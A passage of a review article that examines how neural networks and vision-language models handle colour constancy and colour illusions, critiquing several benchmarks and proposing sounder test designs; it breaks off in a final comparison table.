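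Tests of colour constancy in machines should assess surfaces and lights separately. A system may estimate the colour of the light to within a degree but never use that estimate to judge an object's colour, and it can also judge objects well while describing the light badly. Asking a model "What colour is the light?" is therefore a poor test of its colour constancy.

### A network that learned surfaces under 279 lights

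Flachot and colleagues trained networks to judge surfaces directly, without requiring them to estimate the light. They rendered 2,115 object shapes floating in a simple room, gave the objects 1,600 Munsell surfaces, and lit the scenes with 279 natural lights. Their main network, DeepCC, received three cone responses for each pixel and had to identify the object's Munsell chip. A control network, Deep65, had the same design and was trained on as many images, all lit by one standard daylight.

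The test used 330 of the chips under four new lights. DeepCC's median accuracy was 80% for the exact chip, and its constancy index was above 0.83 on three quarters of the images. Deep65's median accuracy was zero, so the network needed training on the surfaces under varied lights to recognise them under new ones. DeepCC did better under the yellow light (mean index 0.96) than under the red one (0.82), probably because its training lights, like daylight, varied mostly between blue and yellow.

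Flachot and colleagues cut objects out of their scenes and placed them in a room lit by a different light, leaving the objects' pixels unchanged. DeepCC's median accuracy fell to zero, and its errors tended to grow with the difference between the two lights. A name table applied to the object would have given the same answer in both rooms. DeepCC chose the wrong surface because it was using the misleading surroundings to interpret the object.

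Flachot and colleagues also report that DeepCC beat von Kries scaling with the exact light, with a median error of 0 ΔE against 2.9. The comparison favours the network because DeepCC chose one of 1,600 chips and so could be exactly right, whereas von Kries scaling computes a colour that will rarely match a chip exactly. Neighbouring chips are about 7.5 ΔE apart, so a colour that is off by 2.9 would often still be closest to the correct chip.

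Larger standard networks, such as ResNet-50, had even higher median accuracies, of 100%, but they represented colour less as people do. Flachot and colleagues reduced each network's pattern of similarities between chips to a three-dimensional map and fitted it to CIELAB. The best layer of DeepCC matched 88% of the variation in CIELAB, while no layer of the more accurate networks matched more than 53%. A network can therefore have excellent constancy without arranging colours as people do. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the three-dimensional map left out much of the structure in at least one of these networks.

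### A model that takes the same test as people

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues (February 2026) compared a network with people on the same task. Twenty people wearing virtual reality headsets, half in an office and half in a landscape, memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed, and after a minute they had to find the same lizard among five. One had the same surface as the original, and another sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light. Two were between these, and the fifth was beyond the correct surface, further from the lizard that matched the original light.

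The network takes an image and outputs a surface colour for every pixel. It had already learned to do this on other rendered images, and the researchers then trained its later layers on the unaltered office and landscape. They used its output colours to work out which lizard it would have chosen.

They also disabled one cue at a time. They placed the lizards on a leaf that sent the same light under every lamp, added a bright object that always looked neutral, or shifted the scene's average colour to counter the colour of the light. They shifted the average in two ways, by adding coloured objects and by recolouring the surroundings. The table gives the change in the constancy index, in percentage points.

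| Change to the scene | People, office | Network, office | People, landscape | Network, landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf that ignores the light | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Bright neutral object | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Added coloured objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Recoloured surroundings | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

Both people and the network lost most of their constancy when the surroundings changed colour. The added objects reduced the network's constancy far more than people's, although Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's index was unstable in that condition because its outputs for the five lizards were close together.

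Across conditions, the network's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.79 in the office and 0.68 in the landscape. A simple formula based on the colours at edges correlated almost as well in the office, at 0.77, but only at 0.49 in the landscape. The network matched the pattern of human scores better than their size. Its typical error was about 0.9 times the spread of the human scores in each scene, compared with about 1.0 for predicting the average human score every time.

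A second experiment used leaves of four colours. In the office, people's constancy fell when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's, but the network's hardly changed.

### Does constancy learned from labels count as perception?

DeepCC learned from hundreds of thousands of images that came with the correct answer. It clearly has colour response, the weakest sense of perceiving colour, but so does Deep65. Its constancy scores are not evidence of colour experience, since the patient MS showed some constancy without experiencing colour.

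Surface representation is harder to establish, but DeepCC appears to meet Burge's criterion. It gives the same answer for a surface under many lights, and it can misjudge the surface when the background is misleading. Its training on labels does not count against this, because the criterion concerns what a system can do, however it learned to do it, and the network has no labels when it is tested under a new light. Animals also evolved constancy through selection for those that got things right.

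A stronger objection is that DeepCC could have relied on the room, because the walls, floor and ceiling had the same surfaces in every training image. It could have learned how one wall looks under white light, used that wall to estimate the lamp's colour, and corrected the object's colour to match. It would then be a corrected name table that uses a familiar wall instead of a white sheet. The failures with the wrong background fit this explanation equally well. Repainting the room at random would test it, and the recoloured scenes in virtual reality come close to doing so. The other network did very badly on those scenes, but so did people, so that failure alone cannot show that a system lacks surface representation.

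Some evidence comes from inside DeepCC. Flachot and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the chip from each of the network's layers, and constancy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. They did not test whether altering those internal states would change the network's answers accordingly. DeepCC also outputs only a chip number and has no other ability that could use it, such as remembering a fruit's colour or choosing the ripe one.

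## Colour constancy in general vision-language models

Flachot and colleagues trained DeepCC on labelled surfaces, but developers seldom train general vision-language models this way. If one of these models has colour constancy, it probably acquired it from captions. People write "grey coat" whether the coat is in daylight or under a street lamp, so training on such captions could teach a model to allow for the light.

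The benchmark that Yue and colleagues published in October 2026 tests this more directly than most. They generated all the pictures by computer and calculated the right answers from standard colour formulas instead of asking people. There are five tasks:

- The model sees two pictures of a ColorChecker, one neutral and one with a red, blue, green or magenta tint. It picks the neutral one and names the tint (24 pairs).
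- The model sees one skin-coloured patch, shifted in one of eight directions in CIELAB by a ΔE of about 4, 8 or 14. It gives the direction (48 patches).
- The model sees a ColorChecker under one of nine lights, with no correction, and estimates the colour temperature of the light (27 pictures).
- The model sees three patches and decides whether the first differs more from the second or from the third (24 sets).
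- The model names the colour of a patch under different lights, using the eleven basic colour terms (8 patches, 5 lights each).

The table below shows the eight models' scores. The last row gives the average score of a program that always returns the same answer, which can be worked out from the design of each task.

| Model | Picks neutral chart | Names tint | Skin shift, within one step | Temperature error | Orders differences | Raw constancy |
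|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 58% | 25% | 60% | 2,052 K | 79% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 67% | 25% | 52% | 2,133 K | 79% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1,922 K | 79% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | 100% | 100% | 67% | 1,358 K | 75% | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.5V | 100% | 92% | 60% | 1,585 K | 88% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 715 K | 92% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% | 56% | 978 K | 88% | 0.83 |
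| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1,056 K | 88% | 0.85 |
| Constant answerer | 50% | 25% | 38% | 1,900 K at best | 50% | 1.00 |

### Tints, skin and small differences

The two smallest Qwen models both scored 25% because they defaulted to "warm" as the name of the tint. The other six clearly responded to the tint. But picking the neutral chart does not require colour constancy. The ColorChecker has a row of greys whose red, green and blue values are equal only in the neutral picture. A short program could get all 24 pairs right by looking for such pixels.

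Claude Opus 4.7 named every tint correctly but picked the wrong chart in eight of the 24 pairs. If it had mistaken a green-tinted chart for the neutral one, the other chart should have looked magenta by comparison, and it should have answered "magenta". It answered "green", so the mistake may have been in how it reported its choice. Yue and colleagues suggest the prompt's wording and sensitivity along the red-green axis as possible causes.

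In the skin task, the model must judge a shift from a starting colour that the picture does not show. The starting colours are the two skin patches on the ColorChecker. Real skin varies by much more than a ΔE of 14, so the model has to remember what those two patches usually look like, and the task therefore partly measures memory colour. Yue and colleagues say that only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly above chance, but in their results the 95% confidence intervals of all eight models lie above the chance level of 38%.

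In the difference task, the right answer is the pair with the larger CIEDE2000 difference. Ranking the pairs by plain distance in linear RGB gives the same answer in 20 of the 24 sets, so a program that used this crude distance would score 83%. The Qwen models did slightly worse than that and the other four slightly better. With so few questions, the gap between the groups is only two or three correct answers for most of the models, which is weak evidence of a problem specific to Qwen.

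### Estimating the light from a chart

Colour temperature describes the colour of a light by the temperature, in kelvins (K), at which a glowing object would give off similar light. An ordinary warm bulb is about 2,700 K, average daylight about 6,500 K, and the bluish light in open shade can reach 10,000 K. Yue and colleagues used nine values across this range.

Qwen3-VL 32B answered 5,500 K for all 27 pictures, yet its average error of 1,922 K was lower than those of two of its sister models. A program that always answered 5,700 K, the middle value of the nine, would have an error of 1,900 K. GLM-4.5V and the Thinking version of Qwen did better than this baseline, with errors of 1,585 K and 1,358 K, so their answers reflected the light, but only a little. The three closed models had errors between 715 K and 1,056 K, and their answers clearly followed the light.

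Claude Opus 4.7 came within 500 K on 56% of the pictures and GPT-5.4 on 30%, although GPT-5.4 had the smaller average error. Always answering 5,500 K would come within 500 K on 22%.

An average error in kelvins is also misleading, because equal steps in kelvins do not look equally large. Photographers often use a scale called the mired, which is one million divided by the temperature in kelvins and matches visible differences better. An error of 1,000 K is 100 mireds when a model mistakes 2,700 K for 3,700 K, but only 11 when it mistakes 9,000 K for 10,000 K. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that kelvins are uneven but decline to convert the errors to another scale. They still describe the closed models' errors as similar in size to the smallest changes of light that people notice near daylight, a comparison that requires such a conversion.

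The ColorChecker appears in many photographs online, so a model could have learned what its patches should look like. To test this, Yue and colleagues replaced the 24 patches with random colours and repeated the task.

| Model | Error with ColorChecker | Error with random patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 715 K | 1,417 K |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 978 K | 752 K |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,056 K | 1,793 K |
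| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | 1,358 K | 2,189 K |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1,922 K | 1,922 K |

Without the familiar chart, Gemini 3.1 Pro was barely better than a fixed answer, and the Thinking model was worse. Claude Opus 4.7 improved, but its original confidence interval ran from 589 K to 1,411 K, so the improvement may be due to chance.

Yue and colleagues conclude that part of the closed models' advantage came from recognising the chart. That is plausible, but the change also removed the chart's white patch, and white surfaces are especially useful for judging the light. A model that relied on white surfaces, without recognising the chart, would also have done worse. Shuffling the chart's patches would separate these explanations, because it would remove the familiar layout but keep the white patch.

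Claude's result with random patches is the study's best evidence that a general model can work out the colour of the light from unfamiliar surfaces. But it doesn't show how models judge the surfaces themselves, which only the fifth task was meant to test.

### One patch under five lights

For the fifth task, Yue and colleagues rendered each of eight ColorChecker patches under lights of 2,700, 4,200, 6,500, 7,500 and 9,000 K. Their raw constancy score is the share of a patch's five pictures that the model gave the patch's most common name, averaged over the patches. If a model calls a patch "grey" under three lights, "brown" under the warmest and "blue" under the coolest, that patch scores 3/5.

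The models scored between 0.68 and 0.85, or 27 to 34 of the 40 pictures. A high score does not necessarily show colour constancy, because the score measures whether the answer stays the same, regardless of whether it is right. A program answering "red" to everything would score a perfect 1.0. Qwen3-VL 8B got part of its 0.78 by answering "brown" for nearly every warm-looking patch.

Yue and colleagues point out this problem and offer a second score, which counts only the patches that a model named correctly under the 6,500 K light. Seven of the eight models then tie at 0.733, and Qwen3-VL 30B falls to 0.500. Only two or three patches per model qualified, with five pictures per patch, so 0.733 must be 11 pictures out of 15 and 0.500 must be 5 out of 10. The comparison between the leading models of three companies is therefore based on 15 pictures per model.

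The second score doesn't fix the flaw either. A program that answers "green" to everything would still score 1.0 if one of the patches is green. That patch qualifies because "green" is the right name for it in daylight, and the program gives it the same name under all five lights. A sound score would require the right name under every light and include every patch.

Even a higher score would not make this task a valid test of colour constancy, because each picture seems to have shown only one patch. Yue and colleagues describe rendering a single patch value under each light, their sample shows the same patch under two lights, and they mention no surrounding scene. As with the single pixel of grey or brown paper, such a picture doesn't contain enough information to separate the colour of the surface from the colour of the light.

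A perfect perceiver should therefore fail the test. It has no reason to call an orange-brown rectangle "grey", even if the programmer made the picture from a grey patch. A system would answer "grey" only by luck, out of habit, or because it used the word unusually broadly.

This may also explain the tie. If all seven models simply named the pixel colours, and three well-chosen patches kept their usual names in 11 of the 15 pictures, the models would all get the same score. Yue and colleagues have released the raw answers, so anyone could check whether the seven models departed from the usual name on the same four pictures. They conclude that the models have difficulty naming colours under neutral light, not keeping names stable when the light changes. The task cannot support the second part, because it gave the models no way to correct for the light.

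The third task already uses pictures of a whole chart under each light, so an experimenter could fix this by marking one patch and asking the model to name its colour. The patches should be arranged randomly, because a model might otherwise remember which colour belongs in that position.

### When the answer is nearly always "unchanged"

An earlier benchmark did use whole scenes. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, February 2025) introduced ConstancyBench, a set of questions about whether the colour, size or shape of something has really changed. One item pairs a bridge lit up at night with the same bridge by day. The question is "has the actual color of the bridge itself changed?" and the right answer is "No".

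*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 155 models, all of them now old, up from 33 in the first version. The models averaged 59% on colour constancy, 58% on size and 72% on shape. GPT-4o scored 76% on colour and OpenAI's o1 scored 82%.

The expanded version gives the number of questions as 236 in one place and 253 in another. The models' scores are consistent with 236, with 50 questions on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size. The listed sources total 253, with 223 photographs and videos, 25 items from classic psychology experiments and 5 AI-generated images. The researchers also edited some of the photographs.

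This mixture matters because "actual colour" means different things in items from different sources. For the bridge, it means the colour of the paint, so a model has to disregard the difference in pixel values. Other items ask about small squares inside larger shapes. These are probably figures in which identical patches look different, so the actual colour is the pixel value. A program that compared pixels would get the squares right and the bridge wrong, but an average score over both kinds of item would not show this.

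A more serious weakness is that the correct answers to the colour questions hardly vary. The project's dataset page, *perceptual constancy* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), lists 100 questions with their answers, including 23 on colour. Fourteen are yes-or-no questions, and in every one the right answer is that the colours are the same. Another eight concern the middle square of a Rubik's Cube, which is blue in seven cases. The last concerns a teacup, which is white.

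A program that never opened a picture could answer "the same" to the first group and "blue" to the second. It would get 21 of the 23 right (91%), or 22 if it also guessed that teacups are usually white.

A bias towards answering "the same" could also explain some strange rankings. Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to changes in appearance, but size accounts for only about 10% of the variation in colour scores. In the Qwen2-VL family, the model with 2 billion parameters scored 90%, while those with 7 billion and 72 billion scored 70% and 76%. It would be surprising if the smallest model had the best colour constancy, and it may just have answered "the same" more often.

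The cube questions come closest to a proper test. Blue and yellow are always among the options. The third option varies between colours such as red, green and purple, and is probably the colour that the blue square takes on in that picture. If so, a name table would return that colour, and only a model that allowed for the tint would choose blue. GPT-4o chose "green" on one of these questions. The design would be much stronger if the square were really green in half of the pictures.

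Sun and colleagues' comparison with people is also of limited use, because their method guaranteed high human scores. They tested seven students on the first version, and whenever fewer than 80% answered a question correctly, they rewrote it and tested it on new people.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger benchmark from which these questions come, and a control for models that always give the same answer. The control pairs 45 of the benchmark's questions with twins that have the same wording but a picture changed so that the opposite answer is right. For the bridge question, a suitable twin would show a bridge that had been repainted. A model that always answers "unchanged" would get exactly one question right in each such pair.

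Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the twins. Others showed the reverse. These results give a reason to distrust GPT-4o's 76%, but they don't show how it would have done on repainted bridges, because the pairs cover many abilities besides constancy and Li and colleagues give no separate result for colour.

### Gloss and metal

The most careful recent study of constancy in these models concerns materials, not colour. *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise a glossy or metallic material as the same when the lighting or the object's shape changes. Its images are realistic renderings of objects on a wooden surface, using 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. The results, reported in November 2026, cover 12 open models and 420 people who did the same tasks.

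In the basic task, the model sees a reference object and two candidates, and must pick the candidate made of the same material as the reference. The two candidates have the same shape and the same kind of lighting, but either the shape or the lighting differs from the reference. Harder versions add pictures as context, and then a third candidate. The best model overall was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

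| Version | People, new lighting | Qwen3.8, new lighting | People, new shape | Qwen3.8, new shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 77% | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| Two candidates, context | 74% | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Three candidates, context | 62% | 63% | 65% | 56% |

An open model did as well as people when the lighting changed, but clearly worse when the shape changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the second result may be partly due to their artificial shapes, which include bumpy and ridged spheres. Models have improved quickly, so the ConstancyBench averages are a poor guide to what they can do now. Two versions of LLaVA-1.6, from early 2024, scored 50% on the basic task, the same as guessing.

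The study also claims that models use the context pictures to improve, because accuracy on each model's hardest fifth of the basic questions rose when context was added. But the questions with the worst results on a first attempt include some missed through bad luck, and results on those tend to improve on a second attempt with or without context. Across all the questions, context slightly lowered the scores of both people and Qwen3.8.

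Another task showed two objects and asked whether they were made of the same material. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was right 71% of the time and people 63%. Qwen3.8 was strongly biased towards answering "the same". When the materials differed and Qwen3.8 had reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it still said they were the same material in 40% of cases, compared with 14% for people. A test like ConstancyBench would score this bias as excellent constancy.

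These results do not carry over directly to colour. Gloss depends largely on the sharpness and position of highlights, which a model can detect without working out the colour of the light. The design also does not ensure that the wrong candidate's pixels are closer to the reference than the right candidate's, so a program that compared pixels directly might do better than chance.

### The newest models

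There appear to be no published colour-constancy results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 as of early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from a small set of colour questions in *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). *GardenBench* tested slightly older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, on everyday tasks daily in the second half of August.

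The 12 colour questions use photographs of real palettes with mixed acrylic paint. In one, the model has to say which six of ten listed paints went into the mixtures, which a guess would get right once in 210 attempts. The average score across all the models that accept images was between 50% and 60%, so the models were responding to colour. But some questions ask only what kind of paint it is, and replies that named the right paints but added a sentence were marked wrong, which particularly lowered the scores of Anthropic's models. More importantly, the test doesn't deliberately vary the lighting, so the scores don't measure colour constancy.

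### Pairs of pictures with matching pixels

None of these studies tests colour constancy as the problem requires. Yue and colleagues controlled the light but removed the scene. ConstancyBench has scenes, but its answers are predictable. AppCon-Bench has controlled scenes and a human comparison, but it tests other properties.

A suitable test would show pairs of whole scenes. The two scenes in a pair would have different lights and surfaces, chosen so that the pixels of the object in question match. The two example pairs below use the warm lamp from earlier, with strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4.

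| Pair | Surface and light | Object's pixel (R, G, B) | Right answer | Name table | Object-colour guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey paper, warm lamp | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 | grey | brown | white |
| 1 | Brown paper, white light | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 | brown | brown | white |
| 2 | Blue paper, warm lamp | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | blue | grey | white |
| 2 | Grey paper, white light | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | grey | grey | white |

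The blue paper reflects 0.3, 0.43 and 0.75 of the light in the three bands, which the lamp turns into an even grey.

If each picture counted separately, the name table would score 50%, as would a program that always answered "grey". The test should therefore give credit only when both answers in a pair are right, so all three labelling programs score zero. Some scenes should also contain nothing white, to detect the corrected name table.

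The question should also clearly be about the surface. "What colour would this paper be in daylight?" is less ambiguous than "What colour is the paper?"

The virtual-reality scenes that Heidari-Gorji and colleagues used already provide most of the materials for a similar test. An experimenter could show a vision-language model a picture of the original grey lizard and a picture of the five lizards under a coloured light, and ask which is the same lizard. A model that matches pixels would pick the lizard that reflects the same light as the original, while a model with good colour constancy would pick the one with the same surface colour.

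The average constancy index alone would be misleading here. If the five lizards are evenly spaced, the possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67%, 100% and 133%, so a model that picked at random would average 67%. Researchers would also need to report how often the model chose each lizard.

For a fair comparison, people would have to take the test on the same flat pictures as the model. Their scores in a headset would be too high a standard for a model that receives a single image file, because they had a minute to adapt to each light.

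## Colour illusions as a test of perception

In the checker-shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson created in 1995, a cylinder casts a shadow across a board of light and dark squares. The pixels of a light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it have the same grey value, but almost everyone sees the square in the shadow as much lighter.

Suppose the light square reflects 0.6 of the light that reaches it, the dark square reflects 0.3, and a shadow halves the light on the light square. Both squares then have the same pixel value, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. The illusion arises because viewers apply ordinary constancy to the drawing, so they report a difference that exists on the depicted board but not in the pixels.

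In simultaneous contrast, a simpler effect, a grey square looks lighter on a black background than an identical square does on a white one. If the squares are printed on a flat card under one lamp, people misjudge the surfaces as well as the pixels. The error still makes sense, because a patch with dark surroundings is often in shadow, and a surface in shadow must reflect a larger share of the light to produce the same pixel. In natural images, a medium grey ranks among the lighter values found in dark surroundings and the darker values found in light ones. *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* describes a theory in which perceived lightness follows this ranking.

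Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, tested whether constancy and illusions arise together. They trained 50 small neural networks to work out how much light a surface reflects in computer-generated scenes with uneven lighting. The networks received only pixel values, and their training included no illusions. When shown a patch with a value of 0.5, they overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 on the darkest backgrounds and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. Dark backgrounds also have the larger effect in people.

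Corney and Lotto conclude that an illusion is just the most likely interpretation of an ambiguous image, but some of their results don't fit this. The light in their scenes never exceeded 1, so a pixel of 0.5 requires a reflectance of at least 0.5. Yet in one pattern of rings, the networks gave such a pixel a reflectance of 0.32, which was impossible in their training scenes. Part of the effect probably came from how the networks handled patterns unlike those they had learned from.

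### The argument from shared errors

These results suggest a way to test machines. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, gives a cautious version of the reasoning, which can be set out in four steps:

1. People make these errors because their visual systems use a surface's surroundings to judge it.
2. A model makes the same errors.
3. Two systems are unlikely to share such particular errors unless they use the surroundings in a similar way.
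4. The model therefore probably uses the surroundings as people do.

The first premise is plausible for the checker-shadow picture but less certain for simultaneous contrast. Textbooks usually attribute simultaneous contrast to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells dampen their neighbours without any judgment about surfaces. But lateral inhibition alone does not explain White's illusion, in which grey bars bordered mainly by white look lighter than identical bars bordered mainly by black. Corney and Lotto's networks reproduced White's illusion only when their training included scenes with depth, where surfaces under different light were visible through gaps in a front layer.

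The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a system that makes no such errors may just be ignoring the surroundings. A program that compares pixels will classify the two squares in the checker-shadow picture as the same shade. This is correct for the image, but the program doesn't detect that one square of the board is light and the other dark.

Engineers can produce this result on purpose. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, got Claude Opus 4.6 to score 90% on 630 original and altered illusions of several kinds. For some of the simultaneous-contrast pictures, they cut out the two squares and placed them side by side on plain grey. This makes it easier to tell whether the pixels match, but it removes the surroundings that colour constancy depends on.

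### Similar errors from different processes

The third premise has clear counterexamples. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to remove noise or blur from photographs, which does not require separating surfaces from light. In about 80% of cases, when the networks processed brightness and colour illusions, their output shifted in the same direction as human perception.

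In a closer test, the small networks differed from people. The researchers placed a coloured patch on a coloured background and calculated which patch on a neutral background would produce the same response. People see the patch's colour shifted away from the background colour, but in the small networks it shifted towards the background colour. These networks smoothed colour over fairly large areas, so the background colour mixed with the patch's. A 17-layer network that removed noise much more accurately showed almost no illusion. The small networks' errors were therefore a side effect of crude filtering, even where they matched human errors.

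In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a network that did learn to estimate surface reflectance. The network and seven people matched grey patches under different lighting in the same rendered scenes. Both fell short of perfect constancy, and their errors followed the same regular pattern, growing as the difference in lighting increased. But when the researchers made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings useless as a cue, people lost most of their constancy and the network lost almost none. Removing the shadows from the floor greatly reduced the network's constancy but barely affected people's.

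A stronger test is whether a model can predict human errors that nobody has yet observed. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. When they ran this process in reverse on known illusions, identical patches came to differ in the way people see them differ. They then used a diffusion model to design 40 new illusions. Fifteen people judged the identical patches to be different in 64% of cases, compared with 13% for 40 control pictures. The model captured something relevant to human vision, but perhaps not much, since a program that put one patch on a light background and the other on a dark one would probably fool people too.

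### Famous pictures and new ones

Vision-language models complicate the second premise, because they have read about illusions. A model that says two squares look different may have learned this from a caption. In December 2024, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, tried to avoid this problem by generating 19,000 new pictures, half of them controls without an illusion. There were three types:

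- For contrast pictures, a program drew two squares on backgrounds of different brightness. An image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic scene, such as two areas of wall on either side of a baseball player.
- Stripe pictures followed the same process, but began with coloured stripes alternating with black ones.
- For filter pictures, the researchers took photographs dominated by one colour, such as red, and applied a contrasting filter until no red pixels remained. A player's uniform could still look red.

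Five people judged each picture. It counted as an illusion if it deceived most of them, and as a control only if all five judgements matched the pixels. After extra training on pictures without illusions, the open models answered more than 75% of the control questions correctly but did much worse on the illusions. When asked about pixel values in the contrast pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave answers that matched the pixels 35% of the time and people's judgements 41% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither.

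These figures are weak evidence of human-like illusions. Only pictures that nobody got wrong became controls, so the controls were probably easier even for a model that only measured colours imprecisely. Mao and colleagues also trained vision-only networks to say which of two rectangles was darker, and these exceeded 95% accuracy on controls but did worse on illusions. They could not have copied human descriptions, but the reported drop in accuracy does not show whether the networks erred in the same direction as people.

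The filter pictures are more interesting because the uniform really is red, and a name table would not give that answer. LLaVA-1.5 gave the human answer 68% of the time, even when asked about pixels. This could be colour constancy, but a model could also guess the usual colour of some objects. It may also have seen the original photographs, which came from MS COCO, a public collection widely used in training.

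Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a well-known contrast illusion from the web, and it correctly answered that the two grey squares matched. For a newly generated picture with the same shade of grey, it answered that the squares differed. This looks like recall of the famous picture. In a separate check on an older collection of illusions, 59% of GPT-4o's explanations contained words such as "famous" or "well-known". But the comparison between the two pictures is a single example, and the closed models scored only slightly above chance on colour comparisons even without an illusion, so GPT-4o's answer about the new picture could have been a wrong guess rather than an effect of the illusion.

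### Illusions that are not there

Ullman tested recall more directly by altering famous illusions so that things really were as they appeared. For example, two circles that looked different in size really were different. His ten examples included altered versions of the checker-shadow picture and two other brightness and colour illusions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the original illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the altered pictures, and in nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". Ullman scored the answers himself and did not test people, although the changes were meant to be obvious.

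Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, added a comparison with 52 people and asked separately what each figure was actually like and how it appeared. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people, who often misjudged the actual colours. The researchers then altered the illusions that each person or model had got right, so that the apparent difference was real. People still answered both questions correctly every time, but GPT-4o did so only 14% of the time and Claude 3.5 never did. The models had seemed better than people because they knew the standard answer.

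*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. The study covered 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, and included altered pictures with the misleading surroundings removed. A model earned credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?".

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Altered, surroundings removed |
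|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Program that always reports a match | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the illusions, GPT-5 did little better than a program that always reports a match. Once the picture no longer resembled a famous illusion, it detected 52% of the differences (last column). It still missed the rest, so recall of famous illusions does not explain every failure.

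Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully did not solve the problem. In the size illusions, the instruction raised its score on altered pictures by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84, because the model had mostly switched from one standard answer to the other.

For colour illusions alone, the misleading surroundings lowered the scores of Anthropic's models by 2 points on average, Qwen's by 10 and Google's by 12. The published averages imply a drop of about 20 points for OpenAI's models. Most of these developers' models therefore have the same problem with colour, but in a milder form.

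### How a picture is and how it looks

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, November 2026) gives the best evidence so far that a model's answers about illusions can depend on the picture. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some versions reversed the surroundings so that the illusion favoured the other side, and others removed the surroundings. Watanabe asked the models either how the picture actually was or how it looked.

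Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time when asked about the actual picture, but went back to giving it when asked how the picture looked, even after the prompt stated that the two sides were equal. The table gives the share of answers naming the side that people see as lighter or more strongly tinted. It excludes "same" answers, so 50% means the surroundings had no consistent effect.

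| Picture | Sonnet, neutral question | Sonnet, told the truth | Haiku, neutral question | Haiku, told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous contrast | 100% | 100% | 94% | 79% |
| Checker shadow | 100% | 100% | 48% | 53% |
| Colour contrast | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| White's illusion | 83% | 88% | 79% | 42% |

Sonnet could reason before answering in these tests, and Haiku could not. When Haiku was also allowed to reason, it scored at least 93% on the first three illusions. Without reasoning, it consistently chose the wrong side for colour contrast, much like the small restoration networks.

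Sonnet changed its answer when the surroundings changed, so it could not have produced these results from a memorised answer that one particular side looks lighter. It could also compare the greys. With the surroundings removed, the models usually identified equal patches as matching, and they nearly always detected a real 10% difference in the simultaneous-contrast and checker-shadow pictures.

Recall still affected the models' answers on other illusions. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which destroys the effect, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

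Even the colour results could come from a model that had learned from text that grey looks lighter on a dark background, identified the darker background, and applied that rule. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish an effect on the model's vision from learned descriptions of how such pictures look to people.

### Separating recall from perception

The most informative experiment uses new pictures, versions with the surroundings reversed, control versions with no surroundings, and separate questions about pixels and appearance. The table shows how different systems would answer "Which square looks lighter?"

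| System | Equal greys, left on black, right on white | Backgrounds swapped | Equal greys, plain background | Left really lighter, plain background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | left | right | same | left |
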